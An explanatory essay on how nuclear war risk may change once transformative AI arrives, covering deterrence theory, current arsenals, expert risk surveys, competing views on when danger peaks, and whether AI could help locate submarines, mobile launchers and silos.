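# What happens to nuclear war risk after transformative AI arrives

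## What is being asked, and how dangerous are nuclear weapons today?

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and no state has used one in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. The danger of nuclear war outlasted the Cold War, and artificial intelligence (AI) is now advancing very fast. Nuclear strategists and AI researchers have begun to ask how that danger will change once AI has transformed economies and armed forces. One answer is that it will fall, perhaps almost to nothing, because a single country gains such a lead that no rival can threaten it, or because AI makes arms control easy enough to verify that states give up their nuclear weapons. The other is that it will persist or grow, because several countries may end up with advanced AI, and with it new weapons or new ways to attack each other's nuclear forces. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, Bracken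 (2026) expects the next 15 years to become more dangerous, "perhaps unacceptably so", partly because AI helps to track targets that survive by moving or hiding.

### Before and after

Transformative AI is AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI that is far better than people at nearly all of it. The first term is defined by AI's effects on society and the other two by its abilities, so one can arrive without the other. For example, an AGI that a company kept on its own servers and hardly used would not yet be transformative.

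The transition is the period of years in which AI takes over most research, production and military work. "Before" and "after" refer to the two ends of this period. A single date would be misleading because AI becomes good at some kinds of work well before others, and countries will adopt it at different speeds.

The unevenness is already visible. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. On METR's original chart, this length doubled every four months for leading models, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An update in November 2026 added much longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded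 that the abilities that matter for AI research are still improving fast and getting harder to measure. The doubling rate is more certain than the task lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 either way. Models lag on work that calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America.

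AI research may be among the first fields to be automated. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that, barring a deliberate slowdown, a company will reach the point sometime in 2027 where it would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones.

Nuclear hardware changes much more slowly. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that the United States will keep its Minuteman III missiles in service until at least 2050 because their replacement is at least four years late. Unless automated factories change such schedules, the nuclear forces in place just after transformative AI arrives will be largely the ones that exist now.

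### How deterrence works

Deterring an adversary means persuading it that acting would bring it more harm than gain. Between nuclear powers, the threat of that harm comes from a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing a nuclear attack. When each side has this ability, a first strike would be suicidal, a condition strategists call mutual assured destruction. Deterrence therefore depends much more on how many warheads would survive an attack than on how many a country owns.

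Wealth also matters less than one might expect. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that contests between nuclear states depend less on the balance of power than on the "balance of nerves", meaning which side cares more and will run a higher risk of escalation. He gave the example of Russia, whose economy is about one-fifteenth the size of America's, but over which the United States has limited leverage on anything Russia considers vital.

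States have found several ways to make their weapons survive:

- Missile submarines rely on hiding. The ocean is huge, radar barely penetrates seawater, and a single boat may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that misses one boat has probably failed.
- Silos are underground launch tubes of reinforced concrete. Their locations are no secret, but an attacker has to hit every one, and that uses up a great many warheads.
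- Mobile launchers are trucks that carry missiles and shelter in tunnels or under bridges and netting. Russia and China use them. The United States does not, because Americans would not put up with nuclear missiles on their highways.
- Bombers make easy targets on the ground, but they can take off at the first warning, and a leader can still call them back.

The United States spreads its nuclear weapons across submarines, silos and bombers so that no single breakthrough could disarm it. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who appeared on 80,000 Hours with Winter-Levy, described three ways to defeat such a force. An attacker could destroy the weapons before launch, disable nuclear command and control (the sensors, communications and people that detect an attack and pass on launch orders), or shoot down the missiles in flight. Whether advanced AI would make any of these feasible is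 disputed.

A state that doubts its silos would survive an attack can plan to fire before the enemy's warheads land, a policy called launch on warning. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so a leader has only minutes to decide, using data from satellites and radars that are sometimes wrong. The policy protects the silos but creates some chance of a war by mistake. China, which has long stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles, is now developing an early-warning system. According to Kristensen and Korda, it may also have begun to keep a few warheads on missiles, apparently to strengthen its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

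Counterforce is attack on an enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities. A counterforce attack that left the enemy unable to retaliate would be a splendid first strike. Damage limitation is a less ambitious policy that uses counterforce strikes, missile defences or shelters to reduce the harm from retaliation rather than eliminate it. A planner who thinks war is coming anyway may reasonably prefer to lose ten cities rather than fifty. But these preparations can look threatening to the other side, because forces that could limit damage in a war could also be used to start one.

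Crisis stability exists when neither side gains by striking first, even when war looks likely. Let A be a country's losses if it strikes first and then suffers whatever retaliation the enemy can still carry out, let B be its losses if the enemy strikes first, and let q be the probability that the enemy will strike if the country waits. Counting only these losses, striking first looks better when A is less than q × B, or when q is greater than A/B. If the enemy's ability to retaliate would survive a first strike, A and B are about equal, and a leader would have to be nearly certain of an attack before launching one. If a first strike could cut losses to a fifth of B, a probability of just over 20% would be enough. A leader who knows that the enemy can make the same calculation may put q higher still.

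Those numbers depend partly on the design of the weapons. Suppose two rivals each have 100 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. With one warhead on each missile, an attacker that fired its whole force would destroy 50 silos and face retaliation from the other 50. With ten warheads on each missile, it could destroy all 100 silos with 20 missiles and keep 80 in reserve.

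Arms-race stability exists when neither side would gain by building up its forces faster than the other. Doubling a country's warheads does little to help it destroy submarines it cannot find, so a secure second strike usually stabilises both crises and arms races. But one kind of stability can exist without the other. If one country starts building missile defences, its rival may add missiles for years to keep its retaliation credible, even though neither would gain by firing first on any given day. A treaty that froze the two ten-warhead forces in the example above would stop the arms race but leave each side as tempted as before to fire first in a crisis.

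### Arsenals without a treaty

Kristensen and Korda estimate that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of them were in military stockpiles, available for use, and most of the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. They count 4,012 warheads as deployed with missiles and aircraft. Of these warheads, 2,100 to 2,200 were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. The world total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. The estimated number in military stockpiles rose by roughly 130 in a year, partly because SIPRI reassessed Russia's forces.

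| State | Warheads in military stockpile |
|---|---|
| Russia | about 4,400 |
| United States | about 3,700 |
| China | about 620 |
| France | 290 (January 2025) |
| United Kingdom | 225 (January 2025) |
| India | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 |
| Israel | 90 (January 2025) |
| North Korea | about 60 |

These are all SIPRI estimates for January 2026 unless marked, and some are more certain than others. The head of US Strategic Command put Russia's stockpile at about 4,600 in March. The American figure is derived from Kristensen and Korda's estimate that Russia and the United States together hold about 83% of usable warheads. The Indian and Pakistani figures are as reported in Vision IAS's *Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) Yearbook 2026 Released* (2026), and the North Korean figure is as reported by the German broadcaster DW. China's arsenal is much smaller than the Russian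 and American ones, but China already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either country.

Until February 2026, the New START treaty capped the two biggest nuclear arsenals, those of the United States and Russia. Signed in 2010, it allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and required both to exchange data about their forces. *(Just Like) New START is Over*, by the nuclear analysts Lewis and Stein (2026), mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two governments talked. If that deal existed, it ran out in August. Moscow had offered to keep observing the old limits, but Washington declined because it wanted a better agreement that included China, according to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

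Diplomacy since then has produced only statements. In September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks on a successor should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). On November 19 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it and committed to no cuts (Renshaw and Hunnicutt 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). The vow dates back to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, 41 years earlier (Croucher 2026, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*).

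As of early December 2026, no treaty limits the number of American or Russian nuclear weapons. The remaining limits are mostly practical. America's next land-based missile, the Sentinel, will cost about 81% more than planned, and Russia's Sarmat is more than eight years late and has failed most of its test launches. These delays slow the arrival of new missiles, but either country could still load stored warheads onto missiles it already has, which would be the quickest way to expand. Each side would also have more trouble tracking what the other was doing, because the last treaty's data exchanges have ended.

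### How likely is nuclear war now?

Annual risk is the chance that nuclear war starts in a given year, if it has not started before. Nobody can calculate it from past frequency, because the only nuclear attacks came at the end of a war in which just one side had nuclear weapons. Researchers have mostly relied on asking people for estimates.

The largest survey of specialists is *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. It covered 110 experts on nuclear policy and 41 "superforecasters", people with a proven record of predicting geopolitical events. Respondents estimated the probability that by 2045 "one or more incidents involving nuclear weapons" would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The median estimate was 5% among experts, 1% among superforecasters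 and 10% among a sample of 401 members of the public. Estimates varied widely within each group, and the middle half of expert estimates ranged from 1% to 18.5%.

Converting such a figure to a constant annual probability makes it easier to compare with others. A 5% chance over about 21 years works out to roughly 0.24% a year (1 − (1 − 0.05)^(1/21)). The superforecasters' 1% comes to about 0.05% a year and the public's 10% to about 0.5%. Williams and colleagues did the same for earlier surveys, including the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which forecasters and specialists estimated the probability of several kinds of catastrophe.

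| Survey | Event | Respondents | Median | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock, 1997 | Use in combat by 2047 | 11 nuclear experts | 29% | 0.68% |
| Lugar, 2005 | Nuclear attack within 10 years | 79 security experts | 20% | 2.2% |
| XPT, 2022 | At least 10% of humanity killed by 2100 | 12 experts | 8% | 0.11% |
| XPT, 2022 | At least 10% of humanity killed by 2100 | 88 superforecasters | 4% | 0.05% |
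| Williams and colleagues, 2024 | More than 10 million killed by 2045 | 110 experts | 5% | 0.24% |
| Williams and colleagues, 2024 | More than 10 million killed by 2045 | 41 superforecasters | 1% | 0.05% |

Much of the spread in the estimates comes from differences in the events being forecast. A single bomb on a single target would have counted in the 2005 question, while the XPT question required about 800 million deaths. But experts and superforecasters answered the same question and their medians differ by a factor of five, so the gap between them is a real disagreement.

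It is hard to know which forecasts to trust. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolved within six months, which is weak evidence that they can forecast two decades ahead. The experts know the subject but may not be well calibrated, and few of them came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. No nuclear attack occurred in the ten years covered by the Lugar survey, but there was an 80% chance of that outcome if the respondents' 20% estimate was right. Perhaps the most we can say is that informed opinion puts the risk of a nuclear war that kills more than 10 million people at roughly 0.05% to 0.25% a year, with wide disagreement on both sides of that range. The risk of any nuclear war must be higher, since that includes smaller wars.

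In the same study, Williams and colleagues asked how forecasts would change if various events happened by 2030. Apart from a nuclear detonation, wars made the largest difference. Fighting between Russia and the United States that killed 500 people would roughly triple the median expert's estimate. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan, to which the median expert gave a 25% chance, would more than double it. News that missile submarines had become easier to detect would not change the median participant's estimate. This is surprising because so much retaliation depends on submarines, though easier detection is far from finding every submarine at once.

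AI is only a minor part of the study. One of the 23 policies that Williams and colleagues tested would have the five long-established nuclear powers assess the risks of AI in nuclear command and control and suspend high-risk uses. The median expert thought this would cut the danger by 20%, and the median superforecaster thought 7%. According to Kristensen and Korda, analysts assume that AI is currently used in these systems mainly for support work, such as maintenance and training simulations. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), worries that future uses could leave less time for human judgment and have commanders choosing from options drawn up by an algorithm.

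None of the medians above is conditional on AGI. Each is a single figure for a whole period. Lugar's period ended in 2015, but the others run to 2045, 2047 or 2100, and much of that time could fall after the transition if Lifland and colleagues are roughly right about the pace of AI research. Any assumptions respondents made about AI are included in their estimates and can't be separated out. For example, an answer of 5% could have come from someone who expected a few dangerous years followed by lasting peace under AGI, or from someone who expected the same small risk every year until 2045.

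## Why does it matter whether the risk falls afterwards?

Suppose nuclear war has a 0.5% chance of starting each year. If transformative AI is 50 years away, the chance of a nuclear war before it arrives is 1 − 0.995^50, or about 22%. If it is 15 years away, the chance is about 7%. People who compare catastrophic risks sometimes conclude from calculations like these that preventing nuclear war matters less if AI is coming soon, because there is less time for one to start.

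The 0.5% rate is about twice the median expert's estimate for a war that kills more than 10 million people, but using the lower rate barely changes the comparison. At 0.24% a year, the chance of such a war would be about 11% over 50 years and 3.5% over 15. The benefit of preventive work shrinks in roughly the same proportion over the shorter period. A policy that halved the annual risk from 0.5% to 0.25% would avert about 10 percentage points of risk over 50 years and less than 4 over 15.

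This calculation leaves out any risk of nuclear war after transformative AI arrives. That is reasonable if AI ends the danger, or if it changes the world so much that today's work on nuclear weapons makes no predictable difference later. Something like this is probably at least as likely as not, but it is far from certain. To count as transformative, AI only has to match the effects of the industrial revolution, which many countries, religions and political systems survived. People who pushed for democracy or the abolition of slavery before the industrial revolution also affected life after it, in roughly the direction they intended.

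McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks, which build up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, and step risks, which come from a single event. Nuclear war is a state risk, and the creation of the first superintelligence is a step risk. McAleese thinks that a superintelligence with beneficial goals would stop state risks from accumulating, because it would be "powerful enough to eliminate all further risks". He treats this as following from the definition of superintelligence. But being able to end nuclear risk would not give a superintelligence the authority to do so, and the nine nuclear-armed governments would have to accept its solution or be unable to resist it.

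The same assumption affects the case for slowing AI down. McAleese guesses that each year of delay would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by about one percentage point, because researchers would have longer to make AI safe. But delay also means another year of exposure to every other risk. It would increase the danger of nuclear war only if superintelligence would lower the annual risk. If the annual risk would be the same afterwards, delay would make no difference to that danger, and if it would be higher, delay would reduce the danger.

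### What "peak" can mean

Suppose, for illustration, that the annual risk of nuclear war is 0.5% for the next five years and 2% during a five-year transition. Over the 50 years after that, it could be 0.01%, 0.5% or 1% a year. Adding up the annual risks gives 2.5 percentage points before the transition and 10 during it, or 12.5 in all. The following 50 years would add 0.5, 25 or 50 points, depending on the annual risk.

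| Annual risk after the transition | Summed risk after the transition | Share of the total that falls after it | Chance of a nuclear war within the 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5 points | 4% | 12% |
| 0.5% | 25 points | 67% | 31% |
| 1% | 50 points | 80% | 47% |

The sums are larger than the chances in the last column because a war can start in a later year only if none has started earlier. By either measure, the transition years are the most dangerous in every row, but in two of the three rows most of the risk comes later because it adds up over 50 years.

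Someone who tells us that nuclear risk will peak around the arrival of AGI could therefore mean any of these claims:

- Annual risk is highest before AGI. This is false in the example unless AGI arrives late in the transition, so that some of the 2% years come before it.
- Annual risk is highest during the transition. This is true in every row.
- Most of the total risk comes before the end of the transition. This is true only in the top row.

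Only the claim about total risk supports neglecting what comes later, and that claim is quite hard to satisfy. In the example, it fails once the later annual risk exceeds 0.25%, since 50 years at 0.25% also add up to 12.5 points. The annual risk could fall to half its present level and still leave as much danger after the transition as before and during it. The threshold falls as the horizon lengthens, to 0.025% over 500 years.

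Annual figures also don't show how unevenly the risk is spread over time. The main events of the Cuban Missile Crisis took place within a week in October 1962. President Kennedy later told an adviser that the chance of nuclear war had been between one in three and even. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, puts it at 10% to 50%, partly because the Soviet Union had more than 90 tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba that American leaders did not know about. Even 10% is as much risk as 20 years at 0.5%, or as much as the whole transition contributes in the example. A single crisis on that scale could therefore determine which period is the most dangerous, and forecasters are unlikely to be able to predict when one will occur.

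### When would the danger be greatest?

Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* about when the risk would peak. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks it is highest before AGI arrives, when governments know that something powerful is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are to it. A government can count an enemy's missiles, but progress in AI depends on data, code and private computing clusters that outsiders can't easily see. Governments in this position tend to assume the worst, and one may decide to fight now rather than face a stronger enemy later.

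Kreps expects AGI to make such mistakes less likely. For example, it could help leaders forecast how a rival would react to a blockade, or trace the economic effects of sanctions. Rival governments might build separate simulations but agree on how to test them, so they would at least have similar expectations about what leads to war. She therefore thinks a fast and fairly open race could be safer than a slow and secret one.

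Her argument depends on governments being able to follow one another's progress, and she accepts that some of them might prefer secrecy. METR's finding that important abilities are getting harder to measure weakens this part of her argument. However, she assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If Lifland and colleagues are right to expect it much sooner, the period she worries about will be short.

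I would read her main historical comparison differently, however, if the question is whether the danger comes before or after AGI.

She likens the years before AGI to those from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises under deep uncertainty. But those crises came after the invention of the atomic bomb. If AI follows the same pattern, the dangerous uncertainty would begin when AGI arrives.

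Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, thinks the danger lies in how fast AI advances. He predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He describes two ways such rapid change could start a war between states. In a "flash war", automated forces respond to one another so quickly that they do great harm before anyone can step in, as automated trading did in the stock market's flash crash of 2010. In a preemptive war, a state attacks because it fears a rival will soon have AI that could disable its nuclear deterrent. The Cold War powers had years to work out ideas such as mutual assured destruction, but AI could change the military situation within weeks or months.

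These two dangers would probably last different lengths of time. The motive for a preemptive war disappears once the race is over or the weaker side can no longer change the result. A flash war remains possible for as long as rivals keep automated forces facing each other, which could be decades. Brundage's argument is a good reason to expect high risk during the transition, but it doesn't rule out considerable risk later.

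In *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who studies long-term risks, expects the danger to rise and then perhaps fall. A state that begins a nuclear war today can expect retaliation. He argues that a state with a large enough lead in AI might escape it, and could not credibly promise never to exploit that advantage. Because of this commitment problem, a rival that expected to become defenceless might prefer to fight early. Rapid research would also give states more military secrets to keep from each other, and leaders would have less time to understand what new weapons could do. AI tools might eventually reduce these dangers, but Cotton-Barratt expects the dangers to arrive before governments have tools that are effective and trusted. If so, developing those tools faster would shorten the dangerous period. The physicist Mark Gubrud had already claimed in 1997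 that the danger would be greatest as the new technologies emerged.

Cotton-Barratt also has a simple argument for concern that does not depend on these details. Someone who knew nothing about the effects of AI might think it equally likely to divide the annual risk by ten or to multiply it by ten. Starting from 0.25%, the risk would become either 0.025% or 2.5%, for an average of about 1.26%, five times the present risk. Even odds on a tenfold change are only an assumption, but a risk that is already small can rise by much more than it can fall.

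Kreps, Brundage and Cotton-Barratt do not estimate the annual risk after the transition, so any of their accounts could be right even if most of the total danger lies in the decades that follow.

### The time of perils

Some writers expect a lasting fall in risk. Ord takes the phrase "time of perils" from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined that many civilisations invent the means to destroy themselves and that only some learn to control those means in time. Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, at about one in a hundred for the twentieth century and one in six for this century. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity would have about a 16% chance of surviving another thousand years. He concludes that the dangerous period will probably last no more than a few centuries, because people will either bring the risk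 down or destroy themselves.

This reasoning does not apply to nuclear war. Ord points out that a nuclear war would be far from certain to end civilisation. An annual risk of 0.5% implies a war about every 200 years on average, and humanity might go on like that for a very long time without dying out or learning to prevent such wars. So the danger of nuclear war could outlast the time of perils, even if that period has to end eventually.

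In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad shows how much can depend on whether the risk falls later. He starts with a simple model in which every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which equals the value of four centuries if r is 20% and nearly a thousand if r is 0.1%. In this model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth only a tenth of a century, however high the risk is, because those who survive thanks to the cut face the same risk in every later century.

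The result changes if the risk stays at r = 20% per century for N centuries and then drops. When N is small, most of the benefit of reducing this century's risk is f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × V, where f is the fraction by which the risk is cut and V is the value of the safe future. With two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 1% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is worth 1.6 centuries. If the later risk is 0.01% per century, the same cut is worth 160 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the cut is worth only about a tenth of a century at either level of later risk, because the chance of reaching the safe period is so small.

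Thorstad argues that people who think preventing extinction has enormous value need a fall in risk that is early, very large and lasting, and that they have not given good enough reasons to expect one. He considers growing wisdom, growing wealth and the settlement of space as possible causes. Wealth is the most relevant to a world that AI has transformed. The economic argument, which he takes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, is that as people get richer they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety until the risk is close to zero. Thorstad replies that safety benefits everyone, so each country has a reason to let others pay for it, and that some safety technologies carry dangers of their own. Nuclear weapons make the problem worse, because a country that AI had made rich might spend the money on missile defences and set off an arms race.

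Thorstad leaves out the possibility that AI will end the time of perils, since it raises more questions than he could settle in one paper. Bernard (2023) examines that possibility in *Charting the precipice*, written for the research group Rethink Priorities, and breaks the argument into 18 premises. If the premises were independent and each had a 75% chance of being true, the chance that all 18 were true would be 0.56%. Bernard offers this only as an illustration, because the premises are likely to be correlated and some may be unnecessary.

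Many of Bernard's premises are about whether the distant future will be good, such as the premise that animals will not suffer too much in it, and these don't matter for nuclear war alone. Only five are about whether AI will lower other risks and keep them low. They include the premises that AI with beneficial goals will be capable enough to do this, that it will keep those goals, and that no bad actor will ever control it. If the five were independent and each had a 75% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be about 24%, though a partial fall in nuclear risk might not need all five. But Bernard suspects that war between great powers will be harder to prevent than natural disasters, and that AI could make preventing it harder still by speeding up arms races.

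### Quick work and lasting work

The level of risk after the transition matters a great deal when choosing between policies that act quickly and policies that last. We can compare two imaginary policies in the three-phase example, each of which cuts the annual risk by a fifth while in force. A crisis hotline works immediately but becomes useless when the transition ends in ten years. A treaty that cuts arsenals takes those ten years to negotiate and carry out, then works for the next 50.

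The hotline removes 2.5 points of summed risk, a fifth of the 12.5 points before and during the transition. The treaty removes 0.1 points if the later annual risk is 0.01%, 5 points if it is 0.5%, and 10 points if it is 1%. But the treaty might not survive the upheaval. To match the hotline, it would need a 50% chance of surviving if the later annual risk is 0.5%, and a 25% chance if it is 1%.

People who expect the risk to fall steeply and stay low should therefore favour measures that work within a few years. If Kreps is right, the most useful of these would be exchanging information about AI progress before AGI arrives. If Brundage is right, governments should look for ways to stop automated forces from escalating a clash, which would remain useful for as long as such forces existed. If the risk stays near its present level or rises, slow work such as negotiating treaties and training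 specialists deserves much more effort than the calculation at the start of this section implies.

Arsenal cuts also limit how many people a war could kill, whenever it happens. That benefit lasts only if states do not rebuild their arsenals, and automated factories might let them rebuild quickly. Cuts could even backfire, because forces reduced to a level that was safe before the transition might be too easy to destroy afterwards.

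## Could advanced AI find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces?

A first strike that left a rival unable to retaliate would have to hit its submarines, mobile launchers, silos and bombers at almost the same moment. Govind Pimpale, who works on AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks a large lead in AI could make that possible by the mid-2030s. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that the cost of such an attack has protected nuclear forces so far, and that no law of physics rules it out. James Fearon, a political scientist who wrote a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expects states to keep the ability to retaliate even after superintelligence arrives, provided they look after their forces. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani took much the same view on 80,000 Hours, though they were less confident about a case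 where AI jumped from below human level to far above it within months.

Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, considers a surprise attack in peacetime the easiest kind, because the attacker would need to search only for the few submarines at sea. In peacetime Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, and most nuclear powers leave many of their submarines in port and their bombers on the ground. But the attacker would have to keep months of preparation secret. A country that suspected an attack could send its launchers onto the roads and more submarines out to sea, making the search much harder.

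### Submarines

American missile submarines can hide anywhere in tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific. Russia and China keep theirs closer to home in "bastions", seas that their own ships and aircraft can defend. According to *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025), they do this because their submarines have been easier to hear and leave from ports near American allies.

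Sound travels much further underwater than light or radio waves, so navies search for submarines mainly with passive sonar, which listens without giving away the listener. Submarines have been getting quieter while shipping has been making the oceans louder. Stefanick cites the 2009 collision between a British and a French missile submarine in the Atlantic as an example of how hard such submarines are to detect, even by other submarines.

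False alarms also make the search harder. A sensor has to decide whether each faint signal is a submarine or noise, and a search of a large area can involve millions of these decisions an hour. If one decision in 10,000 mistook noise for a submarine, a million decisions would produce 100 false alarms an hour, when there are perhaps ten real submarines in the whole ocean. Operators can make the sensor less sensitive, but then it will miss more real submarines. AI can improve this trade-off by picking out patterns that people overlook, but some of the noise is random and has no pattern to find.

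Submarines also move, so they can slip into water that a searcher has already covered. A searcher with a perfect sensor who needs time T to sweep an area once is certain to find a stationary target within that time. For a moving target, the standard random-search formula gives a 1 − e^(−t/T) chance of finding it by time t, which is 63% after one full sweep and 95% after three.

An underwater drone that could detect a submarine 5 kilometres away and moved at 10 kilometres an hour would sweep 100 square kilometres an hour, so roughly 12,500 drones could cover 30 million square kilometres in a day. After three days they would have a 95% chance of having found any particular submarine, but only about a 60% chance of having found every submarine in a group of ten. Five kilometres is probably generous for a small drone listening for a modern submarine. If the range were 500 metres, the same search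 would take 125,000 drones. No navy has anything like that many, and whether one ever could have them depends on how cheap automated production becomes.

The case for AI rests on sensor fusion, which means combining weak signals from many kinds of sensor. A submarine too quiet for sonar may still leave a wake, disturb the Earth's magnetic field or reflect a laser beam. But every method has limits:

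| Method | What it picks up | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Passive sonar | Sound from machinery and propellers | Quiet submarines, noisy oceans |
| Active sonar | Echoes of the searcher's own pulses | Range of perhaps 50 to 100 km, and the pulses reveal the searcher |
| Satellite radar | Wakes on the surface | Deep, slow submarines leave little trace, and sea ice blocks the view |
| Satellite lidar | Laser light reflected from the hull | Depths of up to about 200 m, and only without cloud or ice |
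| Magnetic sensors | The steel hull | Range of a few kilometres at best, because the signal fades with the cube of distance |

Pimpale accepts that none of these methods would be enough by itself. In his scenario, radar satellites and lidar reveal submarines from above, and underwater drones then follow them. An attacker could wait for good weather, but clear skies over every submarine at once would be rare, and several of the bastions are often cloudy. Submarines can go deeper, slow down or hide under ice, and their navies can play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers as decoys. A submarine in a bastion can also lead its pursuer past friendly warships, a trick that Soviet crews called "delousing".

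Specialists in submarine detection mostly side with the sceptics. Stefanick concludes that missile submarines will probably remain able to retaliate for the next 20 years and beyond. *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026) finds that a threat to them is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades. Of the technologies Sanchez examined, including quantum and space-based sensors, only AI applied to passive sonar improved detection, and it did so gradually.

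But Stefanick's forecast assumes that the United States and its allies will improve their sensors at about the same pace as China and Russia. If they do, the side that is hiding has the advantage, because sensors are much easier to install and maintain near home than in a distant ocean. Pimpale asks what would happen if one country were many years ahead. Such a lead would weaken Stefanick's argument about bastions more than his argument about noise and false alarms, which would be a problem for even a very advanced searcher.

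Something similar has happened before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass US Navy microphones on the seabed between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. When the Soviets built longer-range missiles and kept their submarines near home, the Americans followed them with towed sonar and also tapped Soviet cables. Pimpale quotes a commander of the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s as saying that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were".

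Winter-Levy cites research on this period by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, who think the Soviets were slow to adapt. He adds that the American advantage was never large enough for a splendid first strike. Still, the episode is good evidence that a country's submarines can be vulnerable for years, even without AI.

### Mobile launchers

Truck-mounted missile launchers are much easier to find than submarines. Radar satellites can detect them at night and through cloud, and Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably already collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. AI could search all of this material, and it could be trained to recognize China's launchers using pictures of them in Beijing parades.

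Most public studies assume that the attacker would bombard the whole area where a mobile launcher might be, so AI would help by making that area smaller. Suppose satellites lose sight of a launcher that can drive at 60 kilometres an hour, and a warhead arrives 30 minutes later. On open ground the launcher could be anywhere within 30 kilometres, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If the satellites kept watching until the attack began and the warhead took 10 minutes to arrive, the area would shrink to about 310 square kilometres. Roads make the real areas smaller. Driving faster is a useful defence because, on open ground, doubling a launcher's speed quadruples the area that the attacker has to destroy.

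Lalwani and Pimpale both draw on Thomas MacDonald's *Tracking mobile missiles* (2025), but for opposite purposes. Lalwani uses it to show that the defender has many simple countermeasures, such as netting over roads and vehicles that imitate launchers. In a crisis, the defender could also attack the tracking satellites. Pimpale accepts that these measures work and asks what the attacker would do next.

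Radar satellites now pass over a given region about every 30 minutes, so a launcher can shelter until they have gone. The United States is developing satellites that could watch continuously, and plans to launch the first in 2028. In weeks or months, a defender could cover stretches of road with metal mesh, which blocks radar, and fabric, which blocks cameras. The attacker might then use lasers to detect exhaust gases leaking through the covering, and the defender might seal the covered stretches or run its launchers on electricity.

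By that point the defender would have turned a cheap, mobile force into an expensive network of tunnels, much like those the United States considered for its own missiles in the 1980s and then dropped. But even Pimpale thinks many launchers in such a network would plausibly survive. His argument is strongest for the months between the arrival of new sensors and the completion of the tunnels, especially if the attacker developed the sensors in secret.

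### Silos

To destroy a rival's silos, an attacker must hit all of them hard enough, and before they fire. In *The End of MAD?* (2006), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press analyzed a surprise American attack on Russia. Pimpale reports that they listed 799 targets, including silos, garrisons, airfields and other military sites, and estimated that destroying them would take 2,890 warheads. That is more than three-quarters of today's American stockpile.

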